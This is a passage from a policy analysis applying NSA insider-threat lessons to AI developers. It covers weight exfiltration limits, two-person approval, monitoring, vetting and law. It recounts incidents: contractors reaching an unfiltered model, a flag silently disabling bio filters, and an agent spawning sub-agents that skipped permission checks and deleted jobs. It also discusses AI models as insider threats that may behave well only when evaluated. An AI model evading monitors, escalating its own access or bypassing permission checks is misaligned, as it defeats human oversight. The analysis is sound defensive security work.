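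OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's program has no way to stop. The output also stops if Control Room fails. This resembles Bob Toxen's advice to the NSA because it removes a safety control from the person it is meant to restrain.

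OpenAI lowers the barriers once employees start using a new model for daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on monitoring, and looks especially for data leaving the company or secrets going to unauthorized recipients. It reports that it monitors all internal use in which a frontier model operates other software.

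Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. It was still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop employees from doing so deliberately, which is harder to prevent.

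### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI's framework lists two kinds of outside assurance for its security program. One is certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The other is a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. These checks probably catch basic failures, such as accounts left open after an employee leaves. But the auditor tests the controls the company has described, and the full reports usually go only to customers and partners. The public can't learn from the certificates whether an administrator working alone could copy a model.

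OpenAI also reports that it uses red teams, people who attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It doesn't say in the framework how often they succeeded or whether any of them acted as an employee with privileged access.

Anthropic has opened itself to a different sort of scrutiny. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks.

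METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. The terms, as described in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), are fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

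Under such terms METR could, for example, read the caveats on the six controls and report whether they are serious. Anthropic has not announced that METR will do this, and METR specializes in studying how models behave, which takes different skills from testing locks and login systems. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

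In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. That exercise concerned the monitoring of models, and no published outside test appears to have checked whether a lone employee could get past two-party approval and leave with the weights.

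Embedding evaluators also gives more people inside access, which is the danger Scott Sagan saw in adding guards. But the risk from six more people at a company of Anthropic's size is probably small compared with the value of what they might find.

### Insider and contractor incidents

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. His is the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee, and it involved no model weights. According to prosecutors, he copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

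Ding began copying and pasting material in 2022 and continued for about a year. Abraham Lemma used much the same method at the State Department. Prosecutors said that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. A badge record is therefore weak evidence of where someone is unless something else confirms it.

In an incident at Anthropic that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. They worked for data-labeling vendors, outside companies whose workers write and rate training examples. The contractors obtained an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

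The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, then cut off the access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. The company reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

The controls on model weights seem to have been irrelevant, because the contractors never needed the weights. An API key lets someone use a model only while the key works, so this was much less serious than a theft of the model. The response was quick, but as in several of the government cases, an outsider had to report the problem.

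The same August report revealed a larger failure on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons filters did not run on any of the platforms' traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even someone seeking to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

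The cause was a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off the filters and stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Nobody appears to have done this maliciously, but it shows how much a privileged user could do by changing one setting, and how long the change could go unnoticed if it also stopped the logging that would reveal it.

Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search them afterward. It had one of its models read every message that people had sent in those eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

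- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams
- 378 came from deliberate safety testing
- 62 came from neither

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had harmless or harmful uses. This is good evidence that no large-scale abuse took place, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations.

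Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, but had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The NSA made a similar mistake when it tried to protect its networks without a complete list of the machines on them. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other such problems existed.

In another case, an Anthropic employee who was exempt from logging and automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. The company found out because people noticed the deletion.

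Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake and meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. When the company wrote its report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers, the same gap the NSA had in 2016.

Most of the publicly known incidents are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic published them. The Next Web observed that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the lack of similar reports from other companies is weak evidence that they had no similar failures.

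### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover insider security at frontier developers. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that requirement.

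SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular controls, so a company could comply without a two-person rule as long as it described what it did instead. But a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's statement that it protects weights with multi-party approval can therefore have legal consequences, although a short, general description is easier to comply with than a detailed one.

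The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the Act's voluntary code of practice explains one way to do that. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's requirement also applies to companies that don't sign.

The code is more specific about insiders than the California law. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers insider threats. They are expected to run background checks on people who have or might get access to unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognize and report insider threats. They also have to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. The insider part of OpenAI's framework covers the same points in almost the same order, which suggests that the company wrote it largely to match the code.

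Under the EU code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within about five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore have to report a theft that hurt no one to European regulators, but would have no duty under SB 53 to report it to California.

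Both systems protect some whistleblowers. SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

This protection is fairly narrow. A system administrator who finds evidence of a danger while repairing a server may not count as someone who manages safety risks, and a contractor may not count as an employee. Both would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws. The EU AI Act instead applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and their staff.

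Companies can let staff raise concerns in other ways. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, whether or not it caused harm. If people disagree about disclosing it, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees that group. An employee who disagrees with the decision would need the legal protections to take the matter further.

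## Which NSA controls would work at an AI developer?

Most of the NSA's controls would work at an AI developer, but they would protect model weights much better than training methods. Nobody has published a test of these controls on an AI company's staff, so both claims are inferences from the government's experience and from how AI companies work.

Two published proposals address many of the same issues. RAND (2024) lists detailed measures for each of its five security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for the highest level, at which a company could plausibly withstand an operation by 1,000 experts with years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

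The verdicts in the table are inferences, but the two proposals support many of them.

| NSA control | What carries over | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Approval for every full copy of the weights | It must also cover code that handles the weights and changes to safety settings |
| Fewer privileged users | A short list of people who can read or copy weights | Other researchers need a way to use the weights without reading them |
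| Blocked removable media | Closed ports on machines that hold weights | Ordinary laptops are online, so the block must include personal cloud accounts |
| User activity monitoring | Close monitoring of machines that hold weights | Research is irregular, so unusual activity is weaker evidence elsewhere |
| Continuous evaluation | Repeated screening of the few people with the most access | Companies lack the government's records and must follow employment law |
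| A team that combines warning signs | Nearly everything | It must also cover AI agents |

### Why size protects weights but not documents

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 terabytes if each is stored in two bytes. A thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second or 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

A company can set a much lower limit on machines that rarely need to send anything out. RAND suggests, as an example for some research systems, keeping total yearly output below 1 percent of the size of the weights. For this model, that limit is 20 gigabytes a year. The table compares the three limits, assuming a page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes.

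| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 20 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 100 years |
| One million pages of text (3 gigabytes) | 24 seconds | 40 minutes | 55 days |
| One page on a training method (3 kilobytes) | Less than a second | Less than a second | About 5 seconds |

A limit that delays the theft of the weights for a century would let a collection of documents on Snowden's scale leave within months.

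The limit needs a wide safety margin, because a thief may not need an exact copy. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their stored size. Even a tenfold margin may be too small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. At worst, that would cut the 18.5 days to 4.4 hours and the 100 years to one.

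A limit on outgoing data applies no matter how the thief works. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that through its network. But a strict limit can also delay answers to paying customers. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that output limits were extremely useful and placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and did severe harm.

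Training methods need a different kind of protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. It recommends compartments, which limit knowledge of each method to the people who need it. At the second of the report's five levels, compartments are an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only within the relevant teams. At the third, each compartment has a list of authorized people, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one compartment.

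After 2001, the NSA opened its files widely so that analysts could connect what different offices knew. AI researchers have a similar reason to share, because they often combine ideas from several areas. Some methods also lose their value within weeks, as rivals discover them independently. It would therefore make sense for a company to reserve strict compartments for the few methods that are likely to stay both secret and valuable.

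### Two-person approval

A two-person rule suits model weights better than it suited most of the NSA's files. Snowden moved documents as part of his daily work, but staff at an AI company seldom need to copy a full model. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each copy and fix the number of copies in advance.

Researchers use the weights through programs, and a program that looks harmless can release them little by little, so a rule about copying files is not enough. RAND therefore wants at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, with no emergency bypass. The second person has to understand the code, much as NIST's definition of two-person control requires.

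RAND's fourth security level adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. Without the wait, someone using two employees' borrowed credentials could propose a change and approve it overnight. The wait gives other people a chance to see the change and object.

Thiergart and colleagues would enforce two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Like Bob Toxen's design for the NSA, this is an engineered control that administrators can't simply switch off. Thiergart and colleagues also want one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, and two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works in the secure rooms.

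Both proposals focus on theft, but Anthropic's experience suggests that changes to safety settings need similar protection. The flag that turned off its biological weapons filters stayed in place for eleven months. A second approver might also have thought the flag harmless. An expiry date would have been more reliable, because someone would have had to justify the flag again after, say, 30 days.

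### Fewer people who can read the weights

RAND recommends that its third level allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of its experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

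The disagreement matters less if most researchers can use a model without being able to read its weights. Customers already do this when they send text and receive an answer. RAND describes similar arrangements for research, in which a program accepts a researcher's code or data, runs it with the weights and returns only limited output. The NSA could have reduced its risk in the same way if administrators had been able to maintain servers without opening the files on them.

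Small allowances can still add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get one gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, but all 50 accounts together could take out 600 gigabytes. A complete copy of the example model, stored at four bits per parameter, is only 500 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled enough of these accounts could copy the whole model within a year, so the company also needs a much lower limit on total output.

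### Removable media and personal accounts

The NSA's block on removable media would work almost unchanged on the machines that hold model weights. RAND's fourth security level calls for removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and for keeping phones and laptops away from the equipment.

Disabling USB ports is less effective on ordinary work computers because AI researchers, unlike staff on the NSA's classified networks, usually work online. Linwei Ding took Google's documents by uploading them to a personal account. If a company disables USB ports but allows uploads to private cloud storage, employees still have an easier way to take files.

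Strict network limits may also lead a company to use removable media again. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Any transfer too large for the network limit would travel between buildings on encrypted drives. The company would need its own data transfer agents to carry those drives, and a reliable list of who they are. Toxen's method would suit these trips well, because the person who carries the drive can't unlock it.

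### Monitoring

Monitoring works best where normal activity is simple. At RAND's fourth level, every communication with the machines that hold the weights must match one of a few well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. This should produce far fewer false alarms than monitoring administrators whose jobs involve moving files of every kind. RAND doubts that a company could apply this approach to all its systems.

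Software that looks for departures from normal behavior is hardest to apply on research networks, where it would probably raise many false alarms. A researcher may start an enormous job at midnight, read unfamiliar code and abandon the project the next day, all for good reasons. Comparing activity with assigned work would help, as at the NSA, but researchers often don't know in advance what an experiment will require.

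Decoys are a possible alternative. RAND describes placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, so any attempt to open it deserves attention. Many experts think decoys are ineffective, and a careful insider may recognize one. But a decoy produces few alarms, so investigating them all takes little work.

AI companies also need to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, which the NSA did not need to do in 2013. An access log shows which stored files someone opened, but an employee can ask an unreleased model to produce dangerous information that isn't in any file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export rules, recommends recording prompts and responses for this reason.

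### Screening staff without a clearance system

Continuous evaluation carries over least well, because a company can't search the government's records. It is limited to information it can lawfully buy, ask for or observe.

Thiergart and colleagues propose the closest private equivalent they think feasible. It would sort jobs into five levels by how much access they give to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company would rescreen employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At the top two levels, it would also interview employees and their references.

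The interviews are a useful addition, since the government's automated checks have largely replaced routine interviews. But according to the draft, private vetting is inherently limited, and it remains an open question whether companies can reach the highest security level without government help. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program, includes personnel security as one of its five parts.

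A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Among other things, they may help the companies vet staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but an employee could lose a job because of an error that neither the employee nor the company can see. The arrangement would need some form of independent appeal.

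California law is one reason companies want this help. An employer there that hires an outside firm for a background check must tell the person what the check covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

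Most NSA staff also have to be US citizens, but about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A ban on foreign staff would remove many of the people who build the models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

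A better approach is to match the screening to the access. Just Security proposes a basic check for most employees, a closer look at those who use unreleased models, and the most rigorous checks for the few who can move weights or disable safeguards. It would judge people mainly by their conduct and ties to foreign governments, because nationality is a weak predictor of theft.

Some useful rules need no government records. The draft standard would require people at the third level and above to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Both rules would have applied to Ding's secret work with companies in China. He might have lied about that work, but a company that finds an undeclared second job has a clear reason to suspend the employee's access before it can prove a theft.

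### A team that combines warning signs

The government's insider threat hubs are a good model for AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and legal, with authority to suspend access when warning signs justify it. RAND refers companies to the National Insider Threat Task Force's guidance.

An AI company may find it easier than the government did to see a worker's whole record. Harold Martin moved between so many contractors that no single employer had all of his. A typical AI company directly employs most of its privileged staff and holds their login, building-entry and personnel records. It may not hold all of these for people who work for vendors, such as the contractors who accessed Anthropic's models without permission, so it should require vendors to report concerns about their workers.

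Colleagues are likely to be a better source of warnings than software. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of stealing data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. But Jack Teixeira's unit noticed such behavior and still left his access in place. The team therefore needs a written rule for responding to credible reports, such as limiting the person's access within a day while someone investigates.

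### Would the controls slow research?

AI companies compete on how quickly they can try ideas, so they have a strong reason to resist anything that makes researchers wait. Supporters of a two-person rule usually reply that few actions would need a second person, which is largely true for actions involving model weights.

Suppose 500 researchers each start ten experiments a week, and each approval takes a colleague ten minutes. Approving all 5,000 experiments would take about 833 hours a week, the work of 21 full-time staff. If only 50 of those experiments involve copying weights, changing sensitive code or turning off a safeguard, approving just those 50 would take about eight hours.

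Thiergart and colleagues build this distinction into their design. Inside a weight enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. Outside it, people and AI models can quickly try code that no person has fully reviewed, as long as it runs on confined machines with limited privileges.

This arrangement has two significant drawbacks. Strict controls could slow some safety research more than commercial work, because researchers who study a model's inner workings to find out whether it is safe need direct access to the weights, and RAND notes that much of their usual software would break the rules. The limits on connections between buildings might also make it impractical to train one model at several sites, a problem the draft standard lists as unsolved.

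The reply is much weaker for training methods, because a company can't protect an idea by requiring a second approval for a few actions. People share ideas in meetings, messages and documents all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at their first two levels and noticeable constraints at the third. The fourth and fifth, which restrict travel and remote work, would change how the whole organization operates.

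A company can prepare for strict controls before it adopts them in full. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the highest level within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings, special hardware and staff screening take years, so developers would have to start on them early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any company reaches that level.

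### AI agents as privileged insiders

Keith Alexander wanted to replace most of the NSA's administrators with software. An AI company can now give much of the same work to AI agents, but the agents then hold the privileged access that the administrators had.

When a fixed program can do an administrator's job, it is usually a safer replacement than an AI agent. A program that copies files from one server to another does only that, so any other transfer stands out. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and two runs of the same task may look quite different, so it is nearly as hard to monitor as the administrator it replaced.

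In June 2026 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, proposed that the US government extend its insider risk programs to AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that models now have authorized access to sensitive networks and can act against the wishes of the organization that uses them. Many existing rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model. The paper recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and defining in advance what behavior would lead an agency to revoke a model's access.

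Their proposal concerns government agencies and contractors, but the reasoning applies equally to AI developers, whose agents may work close to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as a possible insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to models.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, and they are right about access. The government's definition of an insider threat includes harm that someone causes unknowingly, so it can cover a model's mistakes without anyone deciding whether the model has intentions. For example, the agent that deleted other people's jobs at Anthropic did damage, apparently by mistake.

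The comparison is weaker in other respects, and the differences affect which controls work:

- **Screening.** A model has no debts, travel or former employers to check. But a company can test it on thousands of simulated tasks before giving it any access, which it can't do with a person.
- **Deterrence.** The threat of prison may stop an administrator from stealing. It is no help with a model, so prevention has to do more of the work.
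- **Monitoring.** Recording everything an agent does raises few of the privacy objections that William Binney's colleagues had to keystroke monitoring. The agent may also act much faster than a person can review.
- **Independence.** Many agents may be copies of one model, with the same weaknesses.

The last difference seriously weakens two-person approval. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only one in 100, but two copies of a model that make the same mistakes would still miss one in ten. A company that lets one agent approve another's work should at least use a different model as the reviewer, and it should still require human approval for weights and safety settings.

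The evidence on how models behave is also limited. Much of what Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behavior, and they acknowledge that models won't necessarily act the same way in real use. Good test results, on the other hand, can understate the risk, because models sometimes behave well only when they appear to be under evaluation. Neither kind of result supports a precise estimate of the risk, but even without one, a company should give an agent no more access than its task requires.

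*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests what companies should disclose about this access: whether models can run commands and change code, how much of that code goes into use without human review, and whether a model can raise its own level of access. No model should be able to do the last of these, for the same reason that Toxen wanted to stop administrators from approving their own requests.

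Agents should also have their own accounts. If an agent works through an employee's login, the records can't show which of them acted. Snowden created the same problem by using a colleague's certificate. Even a well-behaved agent can undermine compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone not entitled to see it. An assistant should therefore be able to read only what its user may read.

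### Counting, expiry and outside checks

The NSA's trouble with its privileged users suggests that a company should count its own before it promises to cut their number. It should count accounts by what they can do rather than by job title, and include those of contractors and AI agents. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to versions of a model with weaker safety filters. The company should date the list and keep it, since the NSA could not produce its original spreadsheet when auditors asked for it.

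The developer should also decide what will count as finished before the work begins. "Reduce access to the weights" is too vague to check. A better goal might be to cut the number of accounts that can copy the weights from 64 to 20 by March 1, to have someone outside the responsible team confirm the number from the system's records, and to have it still at 20 or lower six months later. The last condition matters because the NSA's numbers rose again after it had declared the job done.

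Access that expires makes both tasks easier, because forgotten permissions lapse automatically. Under RAND's third level, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend granting privileges only when a task needs them. This goes further than Anthropic's hourly logins, which leave a person's rights unchanged. Access should also end when someone changes jobs. Snowden kept using his old workstation after he changed jobs, and Joshua Schulte kept an open session after the CIA removed his rights.

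Outsiders should then inspect the evidence. The Defense Department's auditors found the NSA's problems by trying the locks and asking for documents. RAND recommends giving an expert outside team real employee credentials and letting it try to steal the model weights. Such a test would show much more than a review of written policies.

Publishing all the results could help a thief. Delaney and colleagues would therefore send details of insider controls to regulators in a confidential annex, but they note that this works only if regulators have the skill to assess them. A company could still publish how many people can copy its weights, when outsiders last tested its controls and whether the testers succeeded. None of these facts would reveal how to get past a control, and the public would learn more from them than it can from the heavily redacted NSA audits.

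### What a protected reporting channel would need

Strict security makes it harder for employees to raise concerns. Monitoring can expose a complaint, and compartments may leave an employee with few colleagues to discuss the problem with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting and protection for whistleblowers at their second level, before most of the strict controls begin.

The government's experience suggests several requirements for an internal reporting channel. The insider threat team should not be able to read reports or see who made them, since some may concern that team. The channel should be open to contractors and system administrators as well as safety researchers, because the people who repair servers may be the first to notice that someone has switched off a safeguard. At least one recipient should be outside the chain of command, such as a board member or an independent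 lawyer, and be authorized to see restricted material. Otherwise an employee may have to choose between staying silent and breaking a secrecy agreement.

Employees also need a safe way to hand over evidence. Monitoring software can't distinguish someone who copies internal documents to support a complaint from a thief. If employees can identify a file in their report and have an authorized investigator retrieve it, they don't have to take anything out of the company. Secrecy agreements should state plainly that they don't forbid such reports or lawful disclosures to regulators.

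Delaney and colleagues ask whether employees can report in confidence that someone is pressuring or trying to recruit them. The company should keep this route separate from the one for complaints about its own conduct, because these employees need quick help from the security team. It should also promise that no one will be fired just for asking for help. An employee who expects to be fired for admitting to a foreign approach, a debt or a threat against a relative has a strong reason to hide it.
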